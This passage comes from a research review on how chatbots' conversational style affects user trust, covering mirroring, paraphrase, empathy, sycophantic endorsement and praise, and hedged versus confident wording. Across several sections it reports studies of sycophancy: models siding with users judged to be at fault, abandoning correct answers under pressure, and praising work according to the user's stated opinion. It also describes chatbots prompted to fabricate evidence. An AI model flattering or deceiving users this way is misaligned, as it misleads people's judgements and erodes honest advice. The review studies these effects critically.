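Average style matching did not differ between the two chatbots, though it declined over the conversation with the fixed chatbot and held steadier with the adaptive one. The experiment was therefore more a test of changing a chatbot's style than of how much it mirrors the user. Brandt and Wang suggest that the changes of tone made the adaptive chatbot seem incoherent, but this came from exploratory analysis, and they did not vary coherence directly. They also tested seven outcomes, and the result for satisfaction (p = .009) narrowly misses the threshold of about .007 that a strict correction for multiple tests would require. The study gives reasonable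 grounds for caution about rewriting a chatbot's style at every turn, but weaker evidence against mirroring in general.

### How far models converge on their users

Models also copy their users without any instruction to do so. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined logs of real conversations with ChatGPT in eight languages, using this measure:

convergence = P(reply uses a word, given that the user just did) − P(reply uses it at all)

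On average, ChatGPT was 44 percentage points more likely to use an English common noun when the user had just used it than it was overall (a score of 0.442). Users scored 0.141 when replying to ChatGPT, and people talking to each other scored between 0.103 and 0.132. The gap was smaller for grammatical words, with ChatGPT at 0.068 and its users at 0.035. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Some of the noun reuse comes from staying on topic, and a long reply has more room for it than a short human message.

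To compare models and people in the same setting, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open models take over one side of existing dialogues from everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. They then compared each reply with the original line. In 38 of 48 combinations of model and dataset, the model reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human had. Models fine-tuned to follow instructions generally matched the previous speaker's language less, though they repeated proper nouns more than people did.

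Current chatbots seem to copy words much more readily than ways of speaking. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) sent models the same requests in several varieties of English and ignored any wording that a reply copied from the request. On their scale, 1 means the replies differ from one another as much as the requests do, and 0 means the user's variety makes no difference. Five deployed chatbots scored at most 0.053 for informal English and 0.009 for African American English. They scored 0.089 to 0.207 for British spelling and 0.116 to 0.502 for Nigerian Pidgin. Training on preference data reduced matching of informal English in all 10 families of open models tested.

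The chatbot that answered "lol" with "LOL" in Volpato and colleagues' transcripts may therefore be unusual. Evaluators should measure repeated words and copied style separately, because a model can score high on one and near zero on the other.

### Paraphrase and empty acknowledgement

A paraphrase shows that the listener took something in, which a bare acknowledgement does not. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, had a voice chatbot interview 15 university students about their use of AI, then asked the students what it had been like. The bot paraphrased the student's answer in 7.0% of its 428 turns and gave a bare acknowledgement in 27.1%. Students who praised its listening pointed to the paraphrases. The acknowledgements annoyed others, one of whom complained that "it just kept saying, wow, that's interesting".

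The study was a set of interviews, with no second version of the bot for comparison and no trust scale. When students discussed trust, they talked mostly about the stakes and what it meant for an organisation to hand an interview to a machine. The study also can't show whether the paraphrases became tiresome because they were empty or because they were frequent. A bot that paraphrased every fourth answer might have become just as tiresome.

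*A Robot That Listens* (Tran, Cha and Jeong, 2025) compared three versions of a robot that asked people nine personal questions, with 20 people in each group. The first version only asked the questions. The second also made sounds such as "uh-huh" and "oh no" while the person spoke, and the third made those sounds and then paraphrased and validated each answer. Average ratings of how well the robot listened were 2.45, 2.6 and 3.4 out of 4, so the sounds alone made almost no difference to the ratings. People in the paraphrase group also talked more than twice as much as those who only got questions.

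Their trust didn't rise, though. The median trust rating was 3.0 out of 5 in the first two groups and 2.5 in the paraphrase group, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .309). Ratings of the robot's empathy and of closeness to it didn't differ significantly either. With groups this small, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect, of roughly 0.9 standard deviations. It still shows that people can feel listened to without reporting more trust, even compared with people whose robot never responds to what they say.

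In virtual reality, words mattered more than body language. Gomez, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Listening and Mirroring*, had 20 people each hold four short conversations with an animated counsellor. In two of them, the counsellor reflected the person's answers and validated their feelings, and in the other two it used neutral, professional language. The researchers also varied whether the counsellor copied the person's smiles, frowns, head tilts and slouching. Reflective language raised the average empathy score from about 44 to 51 (p = .013), while mimicry had no significant effect (p = .273). One participant wrote that the counsellor "used specific words I used. This made me feel seen".

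The reflective version also offered reassurance, so sympathy may explain part of its benefit. Gomez and colleagues didn't measure trust. Their participants disliked being cut off mid-sentence in every version, which suggests that good wording can't make up for interrupting people.

Small signs of listening have had mixed results. In an experiment with 36 young adults, Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, found no significant difference in rapport, empathy or engagement between an avatar that only nodded and one that nodded and said "mhm". The avatar's replies were equally warm throughout, so the nods may have added little. They also describe an earlier experiment, with a human operator steering the conversation, in which users gave higher trust ratings to an agent that acknowledged their emotions in words and facial expressions than to one that gave neutral signals.

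Researchers often separate affective trust, the feeling that someone cares, from cognitive trust, the belief that they are competent and accurate. *Hear You in Silence* (2026) reports that a chatbot that paused as if deliberating gained affective trust but no cognitive trust in a conversation about careers. However, one participant found its advice "more convincing" than a quick reply would have been, so the two may not be separate in practice.

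Users' sense of being understood is a poor guide to how well a model understands them. In *PAIR* (2026), a test of an agent that estimated users' emotions, participants rated the agent's understanding at 5.45 out of 7 on average, but their ratings had little relation to how accurate its estimates were. Participants never saw the estimates and judged by the conversation, as ordinary users would have to.

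### Why the results differ

Differences in design explain some of the disagreement. Chiesurin and colleagues' annotators saw two answers side by side, where even a slight preference decides the choice. Brandt and Wang's participants, like Tran and colleagues', saw one version and rated it without knowing the alternative. Ordinary use is more like rating a single version, so a preference that shows up in paired comparisons may be too weak to matter in a real conversation. The length of the conversation also matters, because a single restatement can only help or do nothing, but over ten minutes people start to notice the habit.

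Each move also gives users something different to notice. Repeating the question makes a short answer complete, and a specific paraphrase shows that the model registered what the user said. A stock acknowledgement would fit any remark, and users notice this when it is repeated. Users may not see a change of tone as attention, and it could just look erratic.

Repeating the question's words is the only one of these moves with direct evidence of raising trust in a particular answer, and that evidence comes from 15 pairs of correct answers. Matching the user's style has made chatbots seem more trustworthy to some users, but Brandt and Wang found no such gain. Specific paraphrase reliably makes people feel heard, but it is unclear whether it raises trust. One small experiment found no effect, and another found a positive effect but paraphrase was at most one part of what it tested. The moves most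 likely to backfire are constantly shifting style to match the user and repeating an acknowledgement until it sounds automatic. Copying someone's posture and expressions seems to have little effect. None of these experiments added reflection or mirroring to both right and wrong answers and recorded which ones people accepted, so it is unknown how these moves affect people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

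## What empathy, praise and agreement do to users

A man who skipped his sister's graduation for a football match might ask a chatbot whether that was wrong. The reply can have a warm tone ("Oh no, what a miserable weekend"), show understanding ("You'd bought the ticket before she told you the date") and endorse what he did ("You had every right to go"). Chatbots often do all three at once. Many experiments have also varied them together, calling the combination empathy or sycophancy, so they can't show which one affected the participants.

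Tone, understanding and endorsement add different things to an answer. Without the remark about the weekend, the man would lose some comfort. Without the remark about the ticket, he might lose a sign that the model has registered a relevant fact. The endorsement is the answer itself, so it isn't strictly a conversational move, even when the phrasing is soothing. Praise can be separate from the answer, like "great question", or part of it, like "your essay is excellent", which is a verdict on the essay.

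### Warmth and shows of understanding

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, most of them around 20 years old, chat with Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For 58 participants, the prompt set the chatbot's warmth and competence to minimal, medium or maximal. For the other 57, it did the same for cognitive empathy (grasping someone's perspective) and affective empathy (sharing their feelings). Each participant saw all nine combinations twice and rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

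The table shows how much the average ratings changed between the minimal and maximal settings.

| Trait raised by the prompt | Perceived warmth | Perceived competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +2.83 | +0.40 | +0.60 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.32 | +0.80 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +1.31 | No significant change | No significant change |
| Competence | +0.86 | +2.97 | +2.31 |

Raising warmth from minimal to medium increased trust by 0.54, and the same change in cognitive empathy increased it by 0.53. Raising either from medium to maximal produced no measurable further increase. A developer whose assistant is already fairly friendly therefore has little reason to expect that making it friendlier will increase trust. A model told to show minimal warmth may have been curt, in which case part of the gain came from removing rudeness.

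Competence had by far the largest effect, but it too was set in the prompt, which described it as a matter of intelligence, efficiency, skill and confidence. Kadambi and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. The 2.31-point difference could therefore be any mixture of justified distrust, if the model gave worse answers when told to be minimally competent, and an unearned reaction to equally good answers in a less assured voice.

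The results for empathy are harder to interpret than the prompts' labels suggest. The cognitive empathy prompt raised participants' ratings of how well the chatbot took their perspective by only 0.31, less than the affective empathy prompt did (0.46). It had a much larger effect on perceived competence. Perhaps a model told to consider the user's goals gives more relevant answers, and people trust it for that. In the table, trust rose only where perceived competence rose. The affective empathy prompt made the chatbot seem much warmer but did not increase trust. This compares averages from two small groups, so it's only suggestive, but it fits the idea that people trust a kind chatbot more when its kindness makes it look capable.

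Kadambi and colleagues found no sign that the effect of warmth on trust depended on the chatbot's competence setting (p = .900). If that is right, warmth adds about as much trust to a chatbot that seems incompetent as to one that seems capable, so people would trust both more without being better able to choose between them. With 58 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Warmth also fell far short of making up for apparent incompetence. If the two effects add up, a very warm chatbot with minimal competence would still score about 1.7 points lower on trust than a cold one with maximal competence.

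In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) found smaller effects of personality. Their 360 participants in Britain and the EU each spent three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight personalities, each combining one trait from each of three pairs: optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Trust didn't differ significantly across the eight personalities (p = .06). When the researchers analysed the traits separately, pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points (p = .02), but emotional appeals made no difference. They also found no effect of authority, but this is weak evidence because people in a separate check recognised the intended trait only 59% of the time.

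Participants trusted the pessimistic chatbots less but tended to give them slightly more of a virtual €10, a difference on the edge of significance (p = .05). An evaluator with only the trust ratings would have expected the opposite. Participants also rated the rational chatbots, which used more numbers, 0.36 points higher on competence. The prompt had told every chatbot to fabricate realistic data and stories, so people were giving credit for invented evidence. Decorative citations carry the same risk, although a rational style involves more than numbers and the study didn't test the effect of numbers separately.

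### Feeling heard by a machine

People can value a reply for making them feel understood, whether or not they believe what it says. *AI can help people feel heard* (2024) reports that messages written by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages written by people, and that the AI was better at detecting emotions. Independent raters judged that the AI kept to emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions. But recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. The models are long out of date, but the effect of believing a message came from AI depends on people's attitudes to machines and may have changed more slowly.

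Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026) found a similar effect for closeness in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. The AI's advantage appeared only when participants believed they were talking to a person. The likely reason, according to PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine*, is that the AI talked more about emotions and about itself, and people responded with personal details of their own. In some of the companion-style replies that Volpato and colleagues collected, the chatbot used the same technique by claiming to have feelings.

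Most people who use a chatbot know that it is one, so experiments that hide this probably overstate how close or understood an ordinary user feels. Evaluators should tell participants what they are talking to. Feeling heard is also a poor measure of trust. In Tran and colleagues' experiment, the robot that paraphrased people's answers scored higher on listening but no higher on trust.

### Taking the user's side

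Endorsement changes what people think of their own conduct. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, including systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average.

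Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with criticism, on seven-point scales.

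| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Repairing the conflict meant apologising, trying to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an endorsing one. This may be partly because the endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

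In the experiment that varied tone and in the live chat, participants also rated the chatbot that took their side 6% to 8% higher on capability and 6% to 9% higher on integrity, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. They rated endorsing replies higher in quality too, which matters if developers train models on such ratings. Participants' belief that they were right rose much more, by 25% to 62%, so a trust questionnaire alone would have greatly understated the influence of endorsement.

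The comparison has no neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues found that people often read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval, so they compared endorsement with disapproval. Endorsement may have raised trust, criticism may have lowered it, or both. In the imagined conflicts, the community had always judged the person whose role the participant took to be in the wrong. The experiments show that people trusted unsound endorsement more than sound criticism, but not whether they would respond differently to endorsement they deserved.

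#### Tone and endorsement tested separately

The experiment with 804 people gives the best available evidence on whether endorsement needs a friendly tone to influence users. Half the replies were warm, informal and human-like, and half were neutral and machine-like. In each style, some replies endorsed the participant and others were critical. Tone did not significantly affect how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, either on its own or in combination with endorsement. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style of a sycophantic reply is unlikely to remove its influence.

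A warm tone weakened the effect of endorsement on one measure of trust, the chatbot's perceived integrity, though the result only just reached statistical significance. The published coefficients suggest that endorsement raised perceived integrity by about 0.6 points when the reply was neutral and by almost nothing when it was warm. People may be quicker to suspect an ulterior motive when a reply is friendly and also tells them what they want to hear.

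In the experiment with 801 people, participants read identical replies but were told that either a person or an AI had written them. They trusted the supposed AI less, by 0.56 points for capability and 1.09 for integrity, but endorsement affected their judgement of the conflict equally under both labels. An "AI" label may lower trust ratings without protecting anyone, and a drop in ratings doesn't prove that users have become more careful. Participants who saw their adviser as more objective were more influenced by endorsement, and people often called the endorsing models "objective" or "fair".

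### When flattery makes agreement look false

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Every version began with a balanced overview and asked for the participant's opinion. Some versions then argued only for that opinion, while others kept presenting both sides. The chatbot was also either complimentary, using phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", or neutral, avoiding praise and emotion.

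Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed on a seven-point scale:

| Manner | Kept a balanced view | Adopted the participant's view |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 4.03 | 3.55 |
| Neutral | 3.71 | 4.09 |

A chatbot that adopted the participant's view seemed less authentic if it was complimentary and more authentic if it was neutral (p = .033 for the interaction), so adopting the view made no difference on average (p = .81). One participant compared the complimentary, agreeing version to a "yes man". Another, who talked to the neutral, agreeing version, didn't think it agreed because of its programming and concluded, "I think I was making good points", although the chatbot had been instructed to agree with him.

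Agreement and praise also each had an effect that was associated with higher trust. Participants felt less irritated and resistant when the chatbot adopted their view than with the balanced version (2.09 against 2.75). Compliments made the chatbot feel more like a social presence (4.10 against 3.56). A flattering chatbot that agrees with everything may therefore gain trust by being pleasant but lose it by seeming insincere, and the net effect could differ between users.

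Sun and Wang's conclusions about trust need some caution. They inferred the combined effect of tone and agreement on trust from a statistical model in which both change authenticity, and authenticity changes trust. They didn't manipulate authenticity, so something else could explain why it was correlated with trust. The praise was also less noticeable than intended, since participants rated the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for complimentary manner and the neutral one 4.81. The complimentary chatbot was also warmer and less formal, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of praise.

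Still, Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different task and a larger sample, and the two results together are more convincing than either alone. They suggest that if a model agrees too readily, instructing it to stop paying compliments, as Anthropic has done with praise of questions, could make its agreement more believable. In Sun and Wang's experiment, 72.9% of people who used the neutral chatbot that adopted their views kept or strengthened their original attitude, the highest share of any group, compared with 57.1% for the neutral chatbot that stayed balanced. This result was exploratory, and attitudes didn't change significantly overall.

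### How much agreement users want

Two experiments that included a model's ordinary behaviour suggest that more sycophancy does not always make a model more popular, although Cheng and colleagues' results could easily be taken to show that it does.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave each of 200 people one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to discuss content moderation, a four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. The default version had no special instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and the other two to be mildly or strongly sycophantic. Average trust was 3.73 out of 5 for the objective version and 4.26 for the default. The sycophantic versions did no better than the default on trust, satisfaction or respect.

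In separate tests on social questions, even the default version validated users in 78% of replies, compared with 50% for the objective version and 94% for both sycophantic ones. The researchers also had a simulated user argue repeatedly for a wrong answer to factual questions. Afterwards, the objective version was right 82% of the time, the default 60% and the strongly sycophantic version 9%. On ordinary exam questions without this pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54%.

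The version that best withstood pressure was therefore trusted less than the default. People were discussing opinions and had no way of knowing how it had done in the accuracy tests, so they weren't knowingly preferring errors. Naveed and Fain note that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so people may have disliked being contradicted or the way the model did it. People's confidence also fell more often with the objective version, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6% for the default, though the evidence for an overall difference was borderline.

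In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that participants rated a chatbot told to be more sycophantic as less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one, and were slightly less keen to use it again. The 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give away or how to update a probability. For each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then chatted with the ordinary chatbot, the more sycophantic one or neither.

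The ordinary chatbot flattered people and was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported their initial leaning. Talking to it still moved people away from that leaning, and the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. In an accompanying survey, 82% of 249 researchers had predicted the reverse. The ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann argue that its advice contained enough useful information to outweigh the bias.

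Sycophancy still did harm in this experiment. The more sycophantic version was 59 points more likely to raise a supporting argument, and it brought people's choices together less than the ordinary one. But it didn't push them further apart than having no chat at all (p = .34). This doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, who compared endorsement with criticism and had no group that went without advice, so they couldn't test whether sycophantic advice is worse than none. The tasks also differed. A chatbot can contribute facts to an investment problem, but it usually has only one person's account of a quarrel.

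These results suggest that users penalise a model for disagreeing more than they reward it for agreeing beyond the level they are used to. Kadambi and colleagues found that the effect of warmth levelled off in a similar way. If this holds for other models, a developer gains little approval by making an assistant more sycophantic but may lose some by making it less so, at least at first. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people come to appreciate an assistant that contradicts them.

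#### Agreement without kind words

A chatbot can support a user's view just by choosing what to mention. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule behind sets of numbers with a chatbot's help. The paper reports that an ordinary GPT chatbot behaved no differently from one told to supply examples that confirmed the user's guess. Users of the ordinary chatbot became slightly more confident over three rounds (d = 0.24). Examples drawn at random from the true rule would have exposed wrong guesses, but the chatbot's examples rarely forced anyone to reconsider.

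PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes a series of experiments, the first of which had 1,083 Americans discuss gun control or, in a control group, pets. One-sided facts changed people's attitudes, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. An evaluator who counts only phrases such as "you're absolutely right" would therefore miss what changes people's minds.

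Users may also mistake praise of their work for a judgement of its quality. Naveed and Fain compared feedback on poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the default model's feedback became more positive in 95% of comparisons when the user claimed to like the work, but in only 2% when the user claimed to dislike it. Even the objective version followed the user's opinion to some extent, at 65% and 7%. The work was the same each time, so much of the praise reflected the user's own opinion.

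In Naveed and Fain's second experiment, 198 people drafted two emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, although people with the objective version added about 15 words on average and those with the mildly sycophantic version about 7. The emails were short complaints about headphones and a noisy neighbour, which most adults can write without help, so the result is weak evidence about harder work.

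### Hedged empathy

None of these experiments tested hedged empathy on its own by comparing the same sympathetic reply with and without a qualification such as "I can't know how this feels". Kadambi and colleagues varied how much empathy the chatbot showed, and Cheng and colleagues compared a warm voice with a neutral one. It is therefore a guess that hedged empathy raises trust, or that it is a more honest kind of sympathy that users see through less easily.

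Related evidence suggests that hedged empathy may comfort people less than plain sympathy does, because the qualification reminds them that they are talking to a machine, and people feel less heard when they believe a message came from AI. It may not reduce trust in the model much, however, since Kadambi and colleagues found no gain in trust from a chatbot that seemed to share people's feelings.

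A more worrying possibility is that a modest opening makes readers trust whatever follows it. In "I can't know how this feels, but you were right to stop speaking to her", the qualification applies only to the feeling, and the judgement about the quarrel is unqualified. A reader may still take the whole sentence as careful advice. Sun and Wang found that agreement seemed more authentic without compliments, which gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, because a restrained manner helped the agreement seem sincere.

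A direct test would compare answers with no sympathy, with plain sympathy, and with the same sympathy plus the qualification, using both right and wrong answers in each case. Otherwise, a rise in trust could come from sympathy in general, a fall could come from reminding people that they are talking to a machine, and researchers couldn't tell whether the qualification itself affected which answers people accepted.

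### Empathy that leaves the verdict alone

Empathic wording has benefits. Feeling understood is worth having even if it doesn't affect any decision. Kadambi and colleagues' participants found a warm chatbot less frustrating to talk to, by about 0.7 points out of 7. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* says that AI may help people write more supportive replies to each other. It also reports researchers' concern that support that is always agreeable and never difficult could weaken human connection if it replaces real relationships.

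Sympathy becomes a problem when a user treats it as evidence that the advice is right, or when the model lets it decide what the advice will be. A developer can therefore keep the sympathy and try to prevent those two effects. (Training a model to be warmer may also make it less accurate, which is a separate problem from how people respond to warm words.)

Some evidence suggests that a reply can be kind and still tell people they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues' experiment on tone included replies that were both warm and critical. The researchers found no significant difference in how right people felt after reading these replies or neutral criticism. If warmth softened criticism too much to be useful, people who read the warm replies should have felt more in the right. Several of Sun and Wang's participants liked a complimentary chatbot that kept presenting both sides. One was pleased that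 it "validated my side, but also offered different viewpoints". These were single replies and short chats, so they can't show whether a model keeps up its criticism through a long argument with an upset user.

The sympathetic words should address the person's situation or feelings, and the reasons should support the verdict. A model could tell the man who missed the graduation, "I'm sorry you two aren't speaking. I think you owe her an apology, because she had told you how much the day meant to her." The first sentence would fit any verdict, so it doesn't suggest that he was right. "It's completely understandable that you went" is riskier because it could mean that his wish to see the match was natural or that his choice was justified, and he has an obvious reason to prefer the second meaning.

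One way to check whether a model's endorsement depends on who is asking is to tell it the same story from each person's side. A model that judges the conflict on its merits shouldn't clear both people of blame. Naveed and Fain tested 1,591 pairs of stories, and the default GPT-5.4-mini told both sides they weren't at fault in 25% of them. The strongly sycophantic version did so in 63%, and even the objective version did in 19%. The check works whatever the model's tone, so it doesn't require deciding which phrases are too warm.

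The model can pass that check and still mislead people if they accept its wrong answers more readily when it is kind. Sympathy may lead users to accept more right and wrong answers alike, even if they can still tell the two apart equally well. For an assistant that gives advice about medicines or debts, a developer might reasonably set a stricter standard, which allows sympathy to make users more comfortable but not more likely to accept wrong answers. No experiment has yet used a mixture of right and wrong answers to test whether sympathetic wording can meet that standard.

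## What confident wording, long explanations and hedges do to users

Unlike the experiments on sympathy, several experiments on how sure a model sounds included both right and wrong answers, so they can show whether wording affects which answers people accept. Confident fluency is smooth, assertive wording that sounds equally certain however likely the answer is to be right. Ibrahim and colleagues class assertive phrasing and a confident tone as "expert mimicry", along with citations and structured responses. A hedge is a phrase that expresses doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but".

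Most of the answers in these experiments came from models that are now several generations old. Those models' error rates are out of date, but the findings on how readers respond to a phrase have probably dated less.

### How users read certainty from wording

People respond very differently to different degrees of expressed doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after various openings, including these:

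| Opening | How often people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. With so few, the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be noise, but the gap between 4% and 88% is far too large to be. The paper's chat models hedged most often with "I'm not sure", which seems to make people discard the answer almost entirely.

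Most answers contain no phrase indicating how certain the model is, and readers tend to take a plain statement as a confident one. If a pharmacist says "Yes, you can take those together", the customer assumes that the pharmacist would have mentioned a serious doubt. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people draw conclusions from what a speaker leaves out. This is reasonable with a pharmacist who does mention doubts, but not with a model that writes "the dose is 20 mg" in the same way whether it has a 99% or a 50% chance of being right.

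*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, meaning the probability it assigned internally to each answer, which users don't normally see. In the first experiment, 122 people read answers with the model's default explanations and estimated the probability that each answer was right. On multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

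People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers paired a right answer with a wrong one, people had given the right one the higher estimate 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The models' own confidence scored 75% to 78%. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o) therefore had useful information about their own errors that their wording didn't convey. Many of the questions were hard for the models, so they got 50% to 63% right. People would probably overestimate a model less on everyday questions, where it does better.

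A model's confident wording may also make users more confident in themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people's confidence in their own judgements followed the confidence an AI system expressed. The effect continued after the AI was no longer involved, and real-time feedback only partly reduced it.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

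In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. One of these groups saw only answers without hedges. For the other two, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The answers were otherwise identical across the three groups.

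People who saw only plain answers got 63.9% of the questions right. Those who saw first-person hedges got 72.8%, a significant improvement. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9%, which was not significantly better than plain answers. The group without the AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

An exploratory analysis separated the AI's right answers from its wrong ones:

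| Group and wording | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges, plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person hedges, plain answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person hedges, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| Impersonal hedges, plain answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal hedges, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Hedging still reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones, probably because it made some people check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of plain ones. Searching tends to turn up evidence that supports right answers and contradicts wrong ones. A hedge can therefore help even when it carries no information, if the user has a source to check and time to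 check it.

First-person hedges also seem to have made people more skeptical of answers without hedges. People in that group accepted 56% of the wrong answers that had no hedge, compared with 67% in the group that never saw one. Impersonal hedges had no such effect. Participants' explanations suggest that first-person hedges led more people to doubt the system itself rather than just the hedged answer, which may have made them doubt its other answers too. About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the system's own limitations, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear", who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

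People rated the system's trustworthiness about the same in all three versions, at 3.90 out of 5 without hedges, 3.86 with first-person hedges and 4.00 with impersonal ones. They were less willing to use the system with first-person hedges, which lowered the rating from 3.25 to 2.91, but not with impersonal ones. The version with first-person hedges helped people most, but a developer who chose by willingness to use the system would have rejected it.

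### When a hedge costs right answers

Hedges may also make people reject right answers. In the 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, each group that saw hedges accepted hedged right answers less often than unhedged ones, by 3 points for first-person hedges and almost 12 for impersonal ones. But neither group accepted fewer right answers overall than the group that saw no hedges.

That loss can still be worthwhile. Let p be the chance that the answer is right. Let W be the drop in acceptance that the hedge causes when the answer is wrong, and R the drop when it is right. If accepting a wrong answer is k times as harmful as rejecting a right one, hedging helps when

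k × W × (1 − p) > R × p

For the first-person hedge, W is 8.4 points and R is 3.0. If both mistakes are equally bad, the hedge helps when the answer has less than a 74% chance of being right. If accepting a wrong answer is three times as bad, the limit rises to 89%. For the impersonal hedge, the limits are 57% and 80%. These numbers come from eight medical questions and an exploratory analysis, so they illustrate the method and shouldn't be used as settings for a product.

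By these estimates, a model that is right 95% of the time shouldn't hedge every answer, even on a subject where errors do serious harm. But p is the chance that a particular answer is right, and some of that model's answers may have only a 60% chance, so it should hedge those. Hedging is a worse idea when the user has no way to check the answer, or when rejecting a right answer would do more harm than accepting a wrong one. For example, a model shouldn't tell someone with crushing chest pain, "I'm not sure, but you may want to call an ambulance".

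Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* suggests using first-person hedges to reduce over-reliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with a system's actual users.

### Calibrated wording

Wording is calibrated when answers with a given phrase are right about as often as readers expect from it. If readers take "probably" to mean a 75% chance, about three quarters of the answers with "probably" should be right. A model can fail at this by using the same phrase for strong and weak answers, or by using a phrase that readers interpret differently.

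In an invented example, a model gives 100 answers and 70 are right. The model's readers assume an unhedged answer has a 90% chance of being right and a hedged one has a 50% chance.

| When the model hedges | Plain answers that are right | Hedged answers that are right | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 70 of 100 (70%) | None given | 20 points |
| Always | None given | 70 of 100 (70%) | 20 points |
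| When it has reason for doubt | 56 of 60 (93%) | 14 of 40 (35%) | 8 points |

Calibration error here is the average gap between the accuracy readers infer and the actual accuracy, weighted by how often the model uses each kind of wording. In the last row it is 0.6 × 3.3 + 0.4 × 15, or 8 points. Steyvers and colleagues use a version of this measure that groups answers by level of confidence.

Readers can't pick out the 30 wrong answers if the model hedges every answer or none. Constant hedging makes people trust the model 20 points too little, and no hedging makes them trust it 20 points too much. With selective hedging, a user who accepted every plain answer and rejected every hedged one would make 82 correct decisions out of 100. Constant hedging could also teach people to ignore hedges. A few of Kim and colleagues' participants already suspected that the system hedged to avoid responsibility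 or to seem thoughtful.

Selective hedging requires a good estimate of when the model is likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues simulated it with data from a second experiment, in which 179 people saw answers that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the ratings from cases where the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In these cases, people estimated the models' accuracy more closely and told right answers from wrong ones better than they did with default explanations. No participant had used a model that chose its phrases this way, so the result shows what such a model might achieve.

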